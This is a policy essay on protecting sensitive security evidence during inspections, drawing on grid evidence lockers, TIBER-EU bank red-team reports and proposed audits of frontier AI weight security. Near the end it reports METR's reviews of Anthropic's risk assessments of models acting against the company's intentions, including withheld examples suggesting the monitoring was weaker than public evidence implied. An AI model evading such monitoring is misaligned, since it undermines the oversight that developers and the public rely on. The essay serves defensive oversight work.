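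Nothing published so far suggests that the intruders reached the AI Office's files on developers. But the AI Office's staff are Commission employees, so the attack on the personnel systems could have exposed their payslips or medical claims. Nobody has confirmed that it did. A spy service could use such records to work out who handles developers' files and who has money troubles or a sick child.

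CERT-EU warned on November 4 that attackers had very likely used ARTEX, the AI hacking tool that criminals and spies adopted that year, against the institutions it protects. It expected automated attacks to become more frequent and more successful, though it did not link ARTEX to the attack on the Commission. The AI Office will be collecting its first detailed answers under Article 91 in the same period, so it should decide where to store them before it requests them.

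### The breach at the CIA

American intelligence agencies have also been breached. On November 24, 2026, news organizations reported a breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyze publicly available information. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, Starks (2026) wrote that the breach followed two intrusions at the FBI and one at the NSA. A source told him that the exposure was limited and involved no classified information. In *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, DiMolfetta (2026) also cited a source who said that the classified systems were unaffected and the disruption was over.

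These assurances came from anonymous people, and the CIA declined to comment. According to the Associated Press's *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026), it was unclear who the hackers were or what information they had compromised. Still, the accounts agree that the separation between classified and unclassified networks held. The Commission could get some of the same benefit by keeping developers' most sensitive files on a network that cannot be reached from its personnel systems or public websites.

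Separating systems protects only the information that staff put on the right one. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that the news and satellite images in such a system aren't secret, but that an adversary could learn a lot from seeing what analysts search for. An adversary could also learn a lot from a regulator's questions. If the AI Office asks only one developer about transfers from its test machines, a spy who reads the request can guess where the weakness is before the developer has answered. The AI Office would therefore need to guard its requests as carefully as the replies. For products, the amended act requires it to send a copy of each request to the national authority where the company or its representative is based, so the questions will be stored on at least two governments' networks.

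## Inspection that leaves the evidence with the inspected company

The AI Office would have much less to guard if its staff read developers' most sensitive files on the developers' own machines, as OCC examiners could still do at large banks after the breach. Auditors of the North American power grid and the authorities that oversee security tests at European banks already do this in part. Their rules keep many detailed files out of the inspectors' offices, but some of the same details still reach those offices in other documents.

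### Evidence lockers on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the electricity grid, and six regional bodies help it audit utilities against them. To show that it follows the cybersecurity standards, a utility may have to submit its firewall settings or a list of its control computers, either of which would help an attacker cause a blackout.

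In 2019, NERC was about to start replacing three older audit-record systems with one called Align. It postponed the launch, partly to make sure the data would be secure and to address stakeholders' concerns, according to NERC's *Align Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). It then decided to store the evidence outside Align, in separate "secure evidence lockers". FERC, the US energy regulator, approved financing for the lockers in June 2020. According to NERC's *FERC Issues Letter Order Approving Financing for ERO Secure Evidence Locker Development*, the reason was that attackers were constantly seeking information that would help them compromise the grid.

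Most public information about the lockers comes from answers NERC gave utilities before the launch, so some details may have changed. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) has a chapter on the lockers' reference numbers, so they are still in use.

An auditor requests evidence through Align. The utility uploads the file to a locker and gets an emailed receipt with the file's hash, its digital fingerprint. From then on, the utility's staff can't open, download or delete the file in the locker, so they have to refer to their own copy if the auditor has a question about it.

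Auditors can read the files but not change them. They work on a virtual desktop, which runs on a server and appears on the auditor's screen. NERC planned to configure it so that nobody could copy a file to a laptop, and to wipe the workspace whenever an auditor logged out. Auditors' notes and analyses stay in the locker. They take away only their conclusions, which they record in Align without the sensitive details, and whatever they remember or photograph from the screen.

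Each utility has a separate locker for each audit, and auditors can open only the lockers for audits they are working on. Regional staff called locker custodians grant access. The system's administrators can't read the evidence, a precaution that might have limited the OCC breach. NERC encrypts each file separately and holds all the keys, so it has to avoid CISA's mistake of leaving copies of the keys near the data.

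Utilities asked whether they could see who had opened their files. NERC refused, arguing that this would be an overwhelming technical challenge and was not normal audit practice. It promised to notify any utility affected by a breach, but planned to keep the access logs for only a year. The OCC's intruders had access for about 21 months before Microsoft noticed them, so under a one-year limit the logs from roughly the first nine months would already have been deleted.

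The system destroys evidence automatically, on a schedule, once NERC no longer needs it for the audit or any enforcement action. NERC described the schedule as aggressive but did not give a number of days. The software deletes each file and then overwrites the space three times. On solid-state drives, overwriting can miss old copies, so it would be safer to destroy the file's encryption key too. NERC accepted that a utility may have to resubmit a file deleted too early by mistake, which seems a minor burden because the utility still has the original.

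### Lockers that utilities run themselves

Evidence placed in NERC's own locker still leaves the utility for a while. A utility that objects can build a locker on its own systems and give the auditors access. The files then never leave the company, which can keep its own record of who opens them.

The utility has to design its locker from scratch and provide the software that auditors need. NERC checks that auditors can use the locker but leaves its security to the utility. This is reasonable for a large company with good security staff, but a small one might build something weaker than NERC's locker. Whatever its size, the utility has to create a new way for outsiders to get into its network. The intruder at CISA got in through this kind of entry point, a remote-access device. A utility's locker should therefore be on its own network, with no connection to the machines that control the grid.

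CIP-014, the standard on protecting important substations from attack, used to have a stricter rule for evidence, which utilities had to keep at their own facilities. FERC's *60-day notice* on the subject reports that NERC wanted to end this exception because its locker now offered a secure way to collect it. The change seems to have gone through, since NPCC's *2023 CIP ERT Overview and Lessons Learned* (2023), a presentation by one of the regional auditors, lists NERC's locker as one of three options for CIP-014 evidence. The utility can also let auditors view the files directly on its own system or log in through a remote desktop.

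Offering a choice is sensible, but NERC's argument for treating all evidence alike is weak. A substation's fences and sight lines can stay the same for decades, so evidence about them has the strongest case for staying on site. The same would be true of the layout of a data center that holds model weights.

### Who gets the red team's report on a European bank

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the computer security of financial firms, requires the most important banks to let a red team attack their live systems, normally at least every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a detailed method for these tests, called TIBER-EU, and is the responsible authority for the largest banks.

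Only a small "control team" and some senior managers at the bank know about the test in advance, so it comes without warning to the bank's defenders, the "blue team". One group of outside specialists studies the bank and its likely enemies, and another then attacks the bank for at least 12 weeks. Test managers from the authority follow the attack through weekly updates.

The red team's report would be extremely useful to a spy. The red team gives it to the control team within four weeks of the end of the attack, and it covers every route they tried, including those that failed, as well as each flaw and its cause. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also requires the testers to work out how they could have taken the attack further.

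The guidance makes the bank responsible for keeping the red team test report and sharing it with the test manager, who must at least be able to read all of it at the bank. The older *TIBER-EU Guidance for the Red Team Test Report* let the bank decide whether to send a digital copy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) now sets the binding rules and requires the control team to give the report to the test managers without undue delay. The test managers can ask for a version without sensitive information, which includes anything an attacker could readily use against the bank's systems.

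The authority therefore decides how much detail leaves the bank. A careful authority will ask for the shortened version and read the full report on site, but the regulation does not stop an authority from collecting everything. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers tests of the largest banks, confirms that the law takes precedence over TIBER-EU.

The red team's report is also only one of several documents that the authority sees.

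| Document | What an attacker would want from it | Can the authority ask for a version without sensitive information? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence report | Employees' passwords found online, exploitable software, ways into the building | No such provision |
| Red-team test plan | The routes the testers expect to use | No such provision |
| Red-team report | Routes that worked and failed, and every flaw found | Yes |
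| Blue-team report | Which steps of the attack the defenders noticed | Yes |
| Summary report | The main flaws and their causes | Yes |
| Repair plan | Each flaw, its cause and when the bank expects to fix it | No such provision |

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) tells banks to leave technical details out of the summary because they are "highly sensitive and for the entity only". But the repair plan covers every finding. For each one, the bank has to describe the shortcoming, the planned repair and the risk of not making it, and name the person or department responsible. Anyone who stole the plan would learn the bank's weaknesses and roughly how long they would remain.

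The plan also goes to more authorities than the red team's report does. If the bank operates in several countries, authorities observing the test from other countries receive the plan and the summary but, under the regulation, not the full report. The bank's regular supervisors get the plan as well.

Timing helps a little, because the bank can repair the worst flaws before the authority receives the repair plan. The blue team has up to ten weeks after the attack to write its own report, and the plan is due eight weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete, so more than four months may pass before the plan arrives. If the testers find something that puts the bank in imminent danger, the control team should have it fixed immediately, even during the test. The flaws still open when the plan arrives will tend to be those that are slow to fix, which are also the most useful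 to an attacker.

An authority could read the full plan at the bank and take away only a list with a number, a severity and a due date for each finding. That would be enough to notice a late repair and ask the bank about it. The regulation requires the bank to provide the plan but doesn't say where the authority has to store it, so the two might be able to agree to keep it on the bank's systems.

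### Code names

Everyone involved in a test should refer to it by a code name instead of naming the bank. The bank proposes the code name at the start, and the name should not hint at the bank's identity. The red team uses the code name throughout its report and removes every mention of the bank. It also has to restrict access to the report and keep a register of all copies and who received them. After a breach, the bank could use the register to work out which copies the thief could have reached.

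A code name protects against casual exposure, such as an email to the wrong person or a report left on a train, but it would hardly slow down a spy service. The red team's report has to include evidence such as logs and screenshots. It also has to list any tools the testers may have left behind so that the bank can remove them, and this list typically gives machine names, internet addresses and email domains. A thief who saw the bank's email domain could identify the bank in seconds. The testers could put these details in a separate appendix that stays at the bank, which would make the code name in the main report more effective.

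The test has a code name, but the testing firm doesn't seem to have one. The summary report names the firm that gathered the intelligence and the firm that carried out the attack. Someone who stole the summary would therefore learn which firms' computers might hold the details the bank left out.

The testers' copies are harder to control because the testing firm may work for many banks. The regulation requires the testers to securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained. They must also store and dispose of other data securely, but the regulation sets no deadline for disposing of it. The ECB wants contracts to cover how long the firm keeps data, how it destroys it and how it reports a breach. This is better than the AI Act, which doesn't expressly require outside experts to delete anything, but the bank still has to negotiate how long the firm may keep the other data.

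Code names would protect AI developers less than they protect banks. DORA covers many large banks with similar systems, so a report on "Project Walnut" could be about any of them. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and the type of chip or the size of a cluster would probably identify the developer.

### What the attestation reveals

At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the attestation names the bank, gives the dates of the test and the length of the attack, and lists the banking functions in scope and the documents the authority examined. It contains no findings and confirms only that the bank carried out the test as the rules require.

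The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that nobody passes or fails the test, because its purpose is to help the bank learn. A bank can therefore get its attestation even if the red team reached all its targets. This probably makes banks franker, since they don't have to hide a bad result to get the attestation. But outsiders learn very little from it about how secure the bank is. A government that received an equivalent attestation for an AI developer would learn that a red team had spent 12 weeks trying to reach the weights, but not whether the team had succeeded.

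The attestation still reveals slightly more than necessary. It can name the suppliers whose systems were part of the test, and the ECB's template has a place for important functions that nobody tested. An attacker would be interested in both, so a bank that shows the attestation to business partners should probably leave those lines out.

### Counting report-days

Reading reports on site helps more the longer a regulator would otherwise keep them. Suppose a regulator collects five red-team reports and stores each for five years. Counting each day that one report is stored as one report-day, that is 5 × 5 × 365, or 9,125 report-days. If inspectors instead read each report at the company over 21 days and keep no copy, they have access for 5 × 21, or 105 report-days, about 87 times fewer.

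The comparison overstates the advantage of reading on site, partly because many findings go out of date long before the five years are up. If a company repairs its flaws after 270 days, only 1,350 of the stored report-days are dangerous, and the advantage shrinks to about 13 times. The advantage stays close to 87 times for the layout of a building.

The count also leaves out inspectors' notes. If an inspector takes home one page of notes about each report and keeps it for five years, there are again 9,125 days on which a thief could find something, and one page is enough to record a weakness such as "nobody monitors the backup server". NERC's rule that notes stay in the locker is therefore as important as its rule about files. Neither rule covers what inspectors remember, which they take with them when they change jobs.

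Reading on site also doesn't protect the company's own copy. If each company keeps its report for five years, reading on site cuts the total from 18,250 report-days to 9,230, or by about half. But if the regulator keeps copies, a thief who breaks in there can take all five reports at once, while the companies' copies are in five different places. Reading on site mainly prevents that single large theft, and does nothing to protect a developer whose own network is the easier target.

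### Can an inspector trust files that the company keeps?

A company that keeps the evidence can also change it. For example, it could remove the worst finding from a report between the inspector's first and second visits, and the inspector would have only memory to check the new version against.

Hashes give the inspector an easy way to check whether a report left with the company has changed between visits. On the first visit, the inspector computes the report's hash and takes it home. A common method produces a hash of 64 characters, and nobody can reconstruct a long report from its hash. On the next visit, the inspector computes the hash again, and if the two differ, someone has changed the file. The inspector should compute the hashes on a trusted device that stays on site, because the company's own computer could be set to show the old hash for a changed file.

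A hash can't show that the file was accurate when it was hashed. With a red-team report, the outside testers could send the hash directly to the authority on the day they finish, so that the bank could not soften the report undetected before showing it to anyone. The European Commission doesn't require this, though it would take about a minute. Documents the company writes itself, such as network diagrams, need a different check. The inspector can choose a few machines at random and see whether they are connected as the diagram shows.

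NERC sends utilities a hash with each receipt. In January 2020 it had no plans to compare hashes automatically later, though it had the idea of doing so in a future version. If NERC kept the hashes after destroying the evidence, it could confirm that a file a utility resubmits a year later is the one the auditors read.

A company could also lose the file, or claim to have lost it. One answer is escrow, in which an independent third party stores a copy and releases it only under agreed conditions. The company could encrypt the report while the inspector watches, then give the encrypted file to the escrow agent and the key to the regulator, so that neither could read the report alone. If each had an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance that thieves got both the file and the key that year would be 0.25%.

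The conditions for release might be a court order, the company's bankruptcy or the disappearance of its own copy. Before leaving, the inspector should check that the key opens the file and record the encrypted file's hash. Escrow costs money and creates one more copy, and a spy service could steal the encrypted file now and wait years for the key. Neither NERC nor the ECB seems to use escrow for these reports. It is probably worthwhile only for evidence that a regulator expects to need in a dispute.

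### Slower reviews and slower comparisons

Without a copy of the evidence, a regulator will find it harder to check an inspector's judgment later or defend a fine in court. Return visits help, because a new inspector can read the same file and see whether the company has made its repairs. The TIBER-EU attestation makes this easier by listing the documents the authority examined, so a successor knows what to ask for. If the authority kept a hash of each listed document, the successor could also check that nobody had replaced any of them.

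Return visits only work if the company lets the inspector back in. A regulator can usually insist, but an assessor that a developer has hired voluntarily can't. Escrow may therefore be more useful to an assessor than to a regulator, provided the developer agrees to it before anyone knows the findings. A regulator that has decided to bring a case has a good reason to copy the relevant pages, and can destroy the copies when the case ends.

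A company that hosts the evidence can also see which files the inspectors open. If they spend two days on the files about backups, it will guess what worries them. It may then fix a real weakness before they ask, which would be good, but it may also delete embarrassing records. Inspectors can hide their interest by opening more files than they need. They can also record hashes of all the files on the first morning, before the company knows which ones they care about, so that they can detect later changes.

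Comparisons between companies are harder to replace. An analyst reading five reports together may quickly notice that three banks set up the same device badly. Align gives NERC some of this ability without the evidence, since NERC can still count which standards utilities break most often. TIBER-EU testers likewise have to sort each finding by severity and by whether it concerns, for example, detecting an attack or recovering from one. Counting findings in these categories would show that three banks had trouble detecting attacks, but not that the same device was the cause.

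Sending the same inspectors to every company would restore some of that knowledge, but those few people would then know every company's weaknesses. Asking a narrow question is safer. When an inspector finds a dangerous setting in a widely used product, the regulator can ask every company whether it uses the product and how it has configured that setting. The answers might take a week, but by then the companies that need to change the setting will know to do so.

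## Proposals for giving AI assessors access without exposing defenses

NERC and the ECB can set rules for evidence because utilities and banks have to let inspectors in. AI developers usually choose their own assessors and negotiate the terms each time. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's paper for the think tank RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to advanced models. That paper and two proposals published shortly before it describe how an assessor could examine a developer closely without taking its secrets away.

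### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, AI engineers, security specialists and staff from leading developers. It consulted other people separately, and 39 experts contributed in total. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues argue for more access with better protection, although a developer has an interest in stressing the dangers of outside access.

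Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. Somebody could steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get around its safety controls. Sensitive material could also leak by accident, thieves could steal an assessor's login, and an assessor's access could stay open after the work ends. Their matrix covers eight types of access, from asking a model questions to changing its weights, and rates how much each type adds to each danger. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. They base the ratings on research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative.

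"Evaluation data and results" is the type closest to an assessor's findings. Hurel and colleagues give it a high rating for accidental exposure but place it among the types with the lowest overall risk. That is reasonable for most AI testing, where the results show what a model can do and perhaps how to get past its refusals. But the matrix marks model theft as not applicable to such results. If the results came from a test of weight security, the main danger would be that they could help a thief steal the model, and that risk would probably deserve a high rating under RUSI's definition.

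The gap reflects the paper's focus on theft of the model more than theft of findings about its defenses. Hurel and colleagues also exclude assessments by government regulators, although most of the controls they propose would suit the EU's AI Office too.

Few of Hurel and colleagues' real-world examples involve outsiders whom a developer had deliberately let in, and two that do are leaks that required no spying. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In another case, a contractor left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Many of the other threats are theoretical, as they acknowledge, so their ratings are best read as informed guesses.

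Their controls are mostly standard security practice applied to AI testing:

- Before the work starts, the assessor passes a check of its "security posture", and its staff go through security screening.
- During the work, assessors log in with hardware keys, see only what the test requires, and use systems that block exports. Someone logs and reviews their sessions.
- Afterwards, logins expire automatically, the developer looks for forgotten accounts, and the assessor destroys its data.
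- The contract requires prompt notice of any breach.

Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer, nearly all the others to the developer and assessor jointly, and none to the assessor alone. This makes sense while the assessor is connected to the developer's systems, but not once the assessor has written a report on its own computers, which the developer can't protect.

The security check is a good idea, but whoever carries it out will learn where the assessor is weak. If five developers each check the same assessor, five companies will have a record of its defenses. It would be safer for one accredited body to do the check and tell the developers only the result.

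### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) introduces the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It proposes that outside auditors examine a developer as a whole, including how it protects its weights, and state how much confidence each audit supports. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

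| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Largely the company's own statements, plus tests of one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2 | Months | Mostly evidence the auditor gathers, including interviews and internal documents | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Direct checks of all important security measures, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
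| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on heavy investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits.

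Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting what auditors see by giving them monitored laptops or having them work at the developer's offices. They also recommend clean rooms, isolated physical or digital spaces where people can read sensitive material but not take it away. Companies negotiating a merger already use clean rooms, often with "clean teams" who may read the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Another suggestion is to compartmentalize the audit, so that different auditors examine different parts of the company.

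These measures need to be much stronger at the higher levels, where audits are more trustworthy but their files are more dangerous if stolen and more people hold them. An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the developer's word on security, so a thief would learn little from its files. An AAL-3 auditor checks the defenses directly and writes down where they fail. At that level, there are several auditors, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports and can inspect their work. The developer's board and executives also get the full report. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work.

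If the developer, two auditors, a security subcontractor and the oversight body each hold the file, the invented 5% yearly risk used earlier, applied to each holder, gives about a 23% chance of at least one theft in a year. The oversight body would also hold files on every developer, recreating the danger of a shared assessor. It could avoid this by reading the reports at the developers' offices and keeping only its conclusions.

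Compartmentalization also conflicts with the proposal for a lead auditor who sees the specialists' findings and looks for gaps between them. Brundage and colleagues want this role because they warn that an audit of one part can mislead people about the whole, for example if a company guards its public service well but leaves its stored weights exposed. But the lead auditor would then have the complete picture that compartmentalization was supposed to keep any one person from having. As a compromise, specialists could tell the lead auditor how serious each weakness is and which systems it affects, but not how to exploit it. The lead auditor could then read the details in the clean room when two findings seemed connected.

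Brundage and colleagues hope that technology will eventually ease this trade-off. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, proves mathematically that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. A developer might one day use one to prove that it ran an approved program on its chips. The method is still too slow for the largest models, and it can't show whether a guard checks badges at the door. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried a related approach, but only on small systems not in commercial use. It uses protected hardware to keep the test secret from the developer and the model secret from the tester.

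### What a clean room looks like

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the most practical description of a clean room. It proposes that internal auditors, who check a company from inside and report to its board, use a virtual desktop for technical material. The desktop would run on a separate network and reach only approved systems, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled. The system would log everything the auditor does except passwords, and record who has handled each piece of evidence.

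The auditor would have to view the most sensitive items, such as details of new vulnerabilities or the keys that encrypt the weights, in a secure room at the developer's headquarters. The room would resemble those where US officials read classified documents. A virtual desktop can't prevent photographs of the screen, so it makes sense to use the physical room for anything that would help a thief.

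Gomez and colleagues also limit who gets in and for how long. General auditors read policies and personnel records on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists use the clean room. In an assessment of weight security, personnel records would also belong in the clean room because they could show who has access to the weights. Access can expire after a set period or be limited to a set number of requests. OpenAI used both limits when it let Apollo Research read the normally hidden reasoning of two of its models.

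An internal team can keep its findings on the developer's own network, but outsiders may not trust a company to assess itself. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Only the internal auditors would read the most sensitive evidence, and the specialists would rely on checked answers to their questions. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic worked roughly this way.

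That arrangement protects the evidence, but it can give assessors a false picture of a company's security. Before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security risks, but it left a known flaw unpatched, which attackers exploited. Someone who read only the policies could have concluded that the company was safe. At least one independent person therefore needs to look at the real systems, even if nobody outside the room ever sees that person's notes.

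### One assessment of weight security, from contract to deletion

Suppose a developer hires an assessor to find out whether a spy service could copy its weights. Four people spend ten weeks at the developer's offices, and their work corresponds roughly to AAL-2. The table combines measures from the three proposals with some from banks and utilities.

| Step | What they see | What they write down | What they take away | What they publish |
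|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on scope | A short outline of the systems | Questions, limits and contacts | The contract | Nothing |
| Check the room | Laptops, network and door locks | The settings they found | Confirmation that the room passed | Nothing |
| Read documents | Diagrams, access lists and accepted risks | Notes on a laptop that stays in the room | Hashes of the files | Nothing |
| Interview and inspect | Staff at work and randomly chosen machines | More notes on the same laptop | Nothing | Nothing |
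| Attack | Routes that work and alarms that stay silent | A log of each attempt | Nothing, and they return all credentials | Nothing |
| Report | The developer's corrections | The full report, stored at the developer | A one-page list of findings | Scope, assurance level and overall result |
| Retest | Repaired systems | Whether each repair works | An updated list | The number of serious findings closed |
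| Delete | The wiped laptops and destroyed keys | The date and the witnesses | A signed record of the deletion | That the deletion took place |

The contract should specify whom to call after a breach, when the assessor will delete its notes, and what happens if the developer refuses to show something. It should also specify what the developer may remove from the public summary, and whether the assessor may tell readers that something is missing.

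In week three, a tester discovers an old account that engineers once used to move weights between data centers. The account still works and can read every stored model. The tester records its name and the route to it on the laptop in the room, then tells the developer immediately, because there is no reason to leave the flaw open until the report is ready. The developer disables the account that afternoon.

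The assessor's office receives one line about this, such as "Finding 7, severe, fixed, retest in week nine". Anyone who stole that line would learn that the developer had once had a serious problem. The full report, which names the account and explains why nobody had noticed it, stays on the developer's network, where the board can read it.

Slow repairs are harder to handle. Suppose Finding 12 is that no alarm covers a link between two buildings, and the repair will take until March. A thief who saw the line "Finding 12, monitoring, due March" would learn what kind of weakness to look for and how long it would last. For such a finding, the assessor should leave the room with only its number and a date to return.

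Before publishing, the assessor lets the developer correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record such objections and explain how they dealt with them. The public summary might then say that four people spent ten weeks trying to reach the weights, that they found serious weaknesses, and that the developer had repaired most of them by the retest. It should also mention anything outside the scope, such as a data center the assessor did not visit. An attacker would gain very little from this, since most spy services already assume that a large company has weaknesses.

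After the retest, the two sides wipe the laptops together and destroy the keys to the assessor's notes. The assessor can keep the hashes, in case someone later publishes an altered version of the report. The four people will still remember a lot. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, which would give some of that knowledge time to go out of date.

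### Working in a room that belongs to the developer

The developer owns the room, the network and probably the laptops, so it could watch everything the assessors do and influence what they find.

The proposals disagree about monitoring assessors. Gomez and colleagues want a log of everything an auditor does, and Hurel and colleagues want developers to review the pattern of an assessor's queries. Brundage and colleagues instead want a test environment that stops the developer from observing the tests at all. A log may be the only way to catch a dishonest assessor or a thief using an assessor's login, but a developer that reads it can guess the next test and prepare for it.

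One solution is to keep the log but stop the developer from reading it alone. The system could encrypt the log and split the key between the developer and the assessor, who would open it together only if they suspected a leak. Automatic alarms could still go off when somebody plugs in a drive or copies an unusual amount of data. The assessor could also bring its own laptops, let the developer inspect them on arrival, and leave them in the room until both sides have wiped them. The developer could still hide a camera in the room, but would risk a scandal if anyone found it.

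Steering is harder to prevent. A developer that chooses which machines to show can leave out the bad ones, so the assessors should choose at random. If 20 of 200 machines are badly set up, a random sample of 15 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has about a 97% chance. But if there is only one bad machine, a sample of 15 will include it just 7.5% of the time. Random checks are therefore much better at revealing general carelessness than at finding a single bad machine, which may be all a thief needs. The red team has a better chance of finding that machine because it looks for the easiest route to the weights instead of checking machines at random.

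Brundage and colleagues also propose remedies that don't depend on the developer's goodwill. Employees could report omissions through a protected channel, perhaps for a reward. Auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues still accept that an AAL-2 auditor has to assume the developer isn't actively deceiving it, since only AAL-4 is meant to rule out such deception.

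The objection is therefore correct, but how much it matters depends on how the results will be used. A developer that wants a private list of its weaknesses gains little by hiding them from the people it has paid to find them. It has more reason to hide them if customers will see the verdict or a regulator will rely on it. So a clean room at the developer's offices may be good enough for finding and fixing problems, but a public claim that the weights are safe needs stronger evidence, including some that the developer did not select.

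### When withheld evidence changes the verdict

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic were not mainly about weight security, but they raise the same problem, because METR read more than it could publish. For its March review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions except where noted. A developer gives up almost nothing by allowing such a statement, and readers learn how far they can rely on the public text.

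The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), went further. It examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

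Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version might have reached the same conclusion by trusting the monitoring too much, and then felt too confident about the next, more capable model.

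METR said publicly that the examples had lowered its confidence, but it did not publish them. An attacker could learn from this that the monitoring was imperfect, but not where. An assessor of weight security could likewise state whether the evidence it can't publish made it more or less confident.

In November the withheld material made a bigger difference. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read that version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

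Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in a related assessment of the company's research speed. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning without that evidence. But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know whether the findings rely on evidence they can't see.

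METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks on that assessment and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers the same kind of access as its own employees, and that this raised questions about their independence. The questions are fair, because an assessor that works on a developer's systems every day is effectively always working alongside the developer. Still, METR went on to publish a less reassuring view than Anthropic's own, which is mildly encouraging, though it is only one case.

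METR may also have learned something about Anthropic's weight security when it read the internal version of the company's *Risk Report* (2026). The public version has a short section on weight security in an appendix about monitoring, but nobody outside the two organizations knows how much more detail the internal version contained. Before sending such a report to a reviewer who is assessing something else, a developer could remove that section and let the reviewer read it in the clean room if it becomes relevant.
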